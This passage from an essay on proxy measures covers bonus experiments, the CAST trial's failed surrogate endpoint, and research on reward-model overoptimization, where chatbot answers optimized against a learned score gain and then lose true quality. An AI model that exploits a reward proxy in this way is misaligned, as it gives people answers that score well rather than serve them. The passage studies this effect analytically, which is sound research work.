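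The studies also provide little evidence about what people come to value, which is the main concern of those who prefer judgement. The factory experiment typically lasted three days at each site, and the Kenyan prizes lasted two years. Hong and colleagues describe the wider literature as mixed, with weak evidence of a trade-off at best. Paying teachers for results in India raised the rewarded marks without lowering the unrewarded ones. Paying American pupils had bad side effects among low achievers but not high achievers.

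A better test would randomly vary both the size of the bonus and whether workers know that someone is checking their quality, within the same factories. It would run for at least a year and put a price on defects, so that the owner could see whether the factory was better off overall. If visible checks removed the trade-off even with large bonuses, that would support using dashboards and remove much of the reason to keep bonuses small. If quality still fell as the bonus grew, the case for small bonuses would be much stronger. To find out whether incentives change people's values, the researchers could then end the bonus and see whether workers returned to their old standard.

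### Heart drugs that suppressed the symptom

Researchers in these studies found the harm by looking for it. Early stopping depends on whether someone in charge would also notice the harm in time, and a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s shows how hard that can be.

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to use the beats as a proxy for that risk and to give drugs that suppressed them. Researchers designed the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing the beats would reduce deaths from disturbed heart rhythm (Pratt and Moye, *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*).

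The trial began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient and kept only those in whom at least one drug suppressed 80 to 90 per cent of the abnormal rhythm, as 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* describes. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. The drugs had therefore already improved the proxy, abnormal rhythm, in every patient who was randomised.

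In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final death count after an average of ten months of follow-up.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The difference is 4.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 2.5 to 7.2. The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Pratt and Moye report that, in the preliminary results, deaths from disturbed rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common with the drugs as with placebo.

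The researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine. They changed the rules to enrol patients with a higher risk of serious rhythm problems, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). The benefit of a drug that prevented such problems would have been easier to detect in these patients. In August 1991 they also stopped this part of the trial early because of excess deaths.

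### Why doctors could not have seen it

At the trial's death rates, a doctor who gave encainide or flecainide to 20 patients for ten months could expect 1.7 deaths, compared with 0.7 if none of them took the drug. About half of the doctors in her position would see one death or none. Even if three of her patients died, she would know that people often die after heart attacks, and she would have no similar group without the drug to compare them with. In every heart recording, she would see signs that the treatment was working.

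She wouldn't have seen the danger in other indicators either. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), the final report on the two drugs, found that fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were equally common in both groups. Tracking everything except deaths would therefore have shown fewer extra beats and no worrying side effects. The researchers still didn't know how the drugs caused the deaths.

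Even a floor on survival itself might not have helped. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports one-year survival of 90 per cent with the drugs and 95 per cent with placebo. A hospital that required at least 85 per cent of its heart patients to survive the year would have kept using the drugs. To set the floor at 95 per cent, it would first have needed to know how many patients survive without the drugs.

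This counts against relying on experienced judgement to notice harm, at least when the harm is a change in how often something already happens. It also counts against Neth's version of early stopping, unless the evaluator has a comparison group. It took about 1,500 patients, randomly divided into two groups, to show that the treatment was causing deaths, even though death is as clear a result as checkmate and everyone involved wanted to prevent it. With 100 patients in each group, a trial would have had about a 30 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

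Supporters of judgement can fairly point out that CAST itself depended on judgement, because somebody doubted a plausible proxy and decided to test it. But they usually have a different role for judgement in mind. In CAST, the researchers used it to choose the question and to decide that deaths were what mattered, then accepted the death count over what the doctors could see.

Medical researchers call a measure used in place of the result patients care about a *surrogate endpoint*. CAST is the best-known case of one failing, but people remember it because the failure was so bad, so it can't show how often such measures mislead. Blood pressure is also a surrogate endpoint, and lowering it has prevented strokes in many trials.

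Before relying on a surrogate endpoint, researchers need evidence that treatments which improve the reading also extend lives. Knowing that patients with better readings live longer is not enough, because this was true of extra heartbeats, which still proved a misleading surrogate. The usual method is to collect many trials of similar treatments and compare each treatment's effect on the reading with its effect on deaths. A strong relationship across these trials is a reason to trust the reading for a similar new drug. It is a weaker reason for a drug that works differently, since that drug might affect the reading and survival through separate mechanisms.

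To find out this way whether a proxy is good enough, researchers first have to count deaths in many trials, which is the slow and expensive work the proxy was supposed to replace. They can then use the proxy for a while, as long as someone occasionally rechecks it against deaths. An education office could check its own proxy by following a sample of pupils into adulthood, but it would wait twenty years for the first result.

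### Pursuing a learned score

Computer experiments can show a proxy failure from start to finish, because researchers can pursue a proxy as hard as they like without hurting anyone. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores any answer. The score is a proxy for what people would prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to track the true quality of a chatbot's answers while it was optimized for a proxy score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained separate proxy models on its labels for pairs of answers. They could then compare each answer's proxy score with its gold-standard score.

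The researchers increased the pressure in two ways. In *best-of-N*, the chatbot writes N answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell as the pressure increased. Larger proxy models led to better gold scores, and the pattern was regular enough for the researchers to predict those scores. Larger chatbots gained less than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at about the same amount of pressure.

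Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe this rise and fall as an established result and note that other researchers have found it in training methods that don't use a separate reward model. They also estimate how the best attainable gold score depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions.

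They measure pressure by K, which expresses how far the chosen answers depart from what the chatbot would normally write. For best-of-N the standard formula is

K = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Choosing between two answers gives K = 0.19, and choosing among 8,192 gives K = 8.0. In their mathematical model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, and the evaluator has M comparisons. They prove that

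gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. K is there because an evaluator who barely departs from the usual answers can't gain much. The other term is there because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. The evaluator can't do better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of a large number of normally distributed values is only moderately above the average.

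Suppose there are 300 comparisons and every answer is relevant, so p = 1. The second term is then ln 601, or 6.4. Best-of-N reaches K = 6.4 when N is about 1,600. Choosing among more answers than that can't raise the limit, because the evaluator has no more information to use.

More data increase the gain, but slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40 per cent, and doubling the gain achieved with 600 would take about 130 billion. In the experiments with the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve. With the two larger proxies, the √(ln M) curve predicted significantly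 better when the labels contained no errors.

This makes it difficult to make a proxy safe by improving it, since each further improvement is far harder to achieve than the last. Limiting the pressure on the proxy is more promising. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule required the evaluator to know how wrong her proxy could be. This rule requires her to know how much evidence the proxy rests on, which she can at least partly look up, though she still has to estimate p.

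The theorem explains why gains run out, but not why the gold score later falls. To show that the limit is roughly attainable, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that scores each answer by its expected true quality given the comparisons. Optimizing that proxy harder never lowers the expected true quality, so the fall must come from flaws in real proxies that this ideal one lacks, such as overconfidence about unusual answers. An evaluator can't tell from the data limit alone how much harm going past it does.

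Both sets of experiments also depend on a gold score, which nobody has for schools or welfare. Aouad and colleagues found the best N for each proxy by checking many values of N and taking the one with the highest gold score. A developer with real users has to keep paying people to compare answers during training. The gold model is also a stand-in for human preferences, and the researchers say tests with people are still to come.

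CAST and the reward models both show that stopping early requires someone to measure the target separately from the proxy, at least in a sample, and compare the results with a group or an earlier version that isn't under the same pressure. The Kenyan trial did both, using an unrewarded exam and 50 comparison schools. Pupils' reports also provided a useful check on teachers' judgement. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils in other schools did.

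An education office could test who first notices harm from rewarding schools for their average mark by introducing the rewards in a random half of its schools. Every term, inspectors, parents and head teachers would say whether each school was getting better or worse, without knowing which schools had the rewards. Another group would judge the schools from a dashboard. The office would also give a broad assessment to a sample of pupils in every school and keep the results secret until the end. If the inspectors noticed a decline within a year, the case for judgement would be much stronger, and the office could rely on them to tell it when to stop the rewards. If the dashboard group noticed it first, the office would do better to publish more indicators. If only the secret assessment revealed the decline, the office would need to keep a comparison group of schools for as long as it rewarded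 marks.
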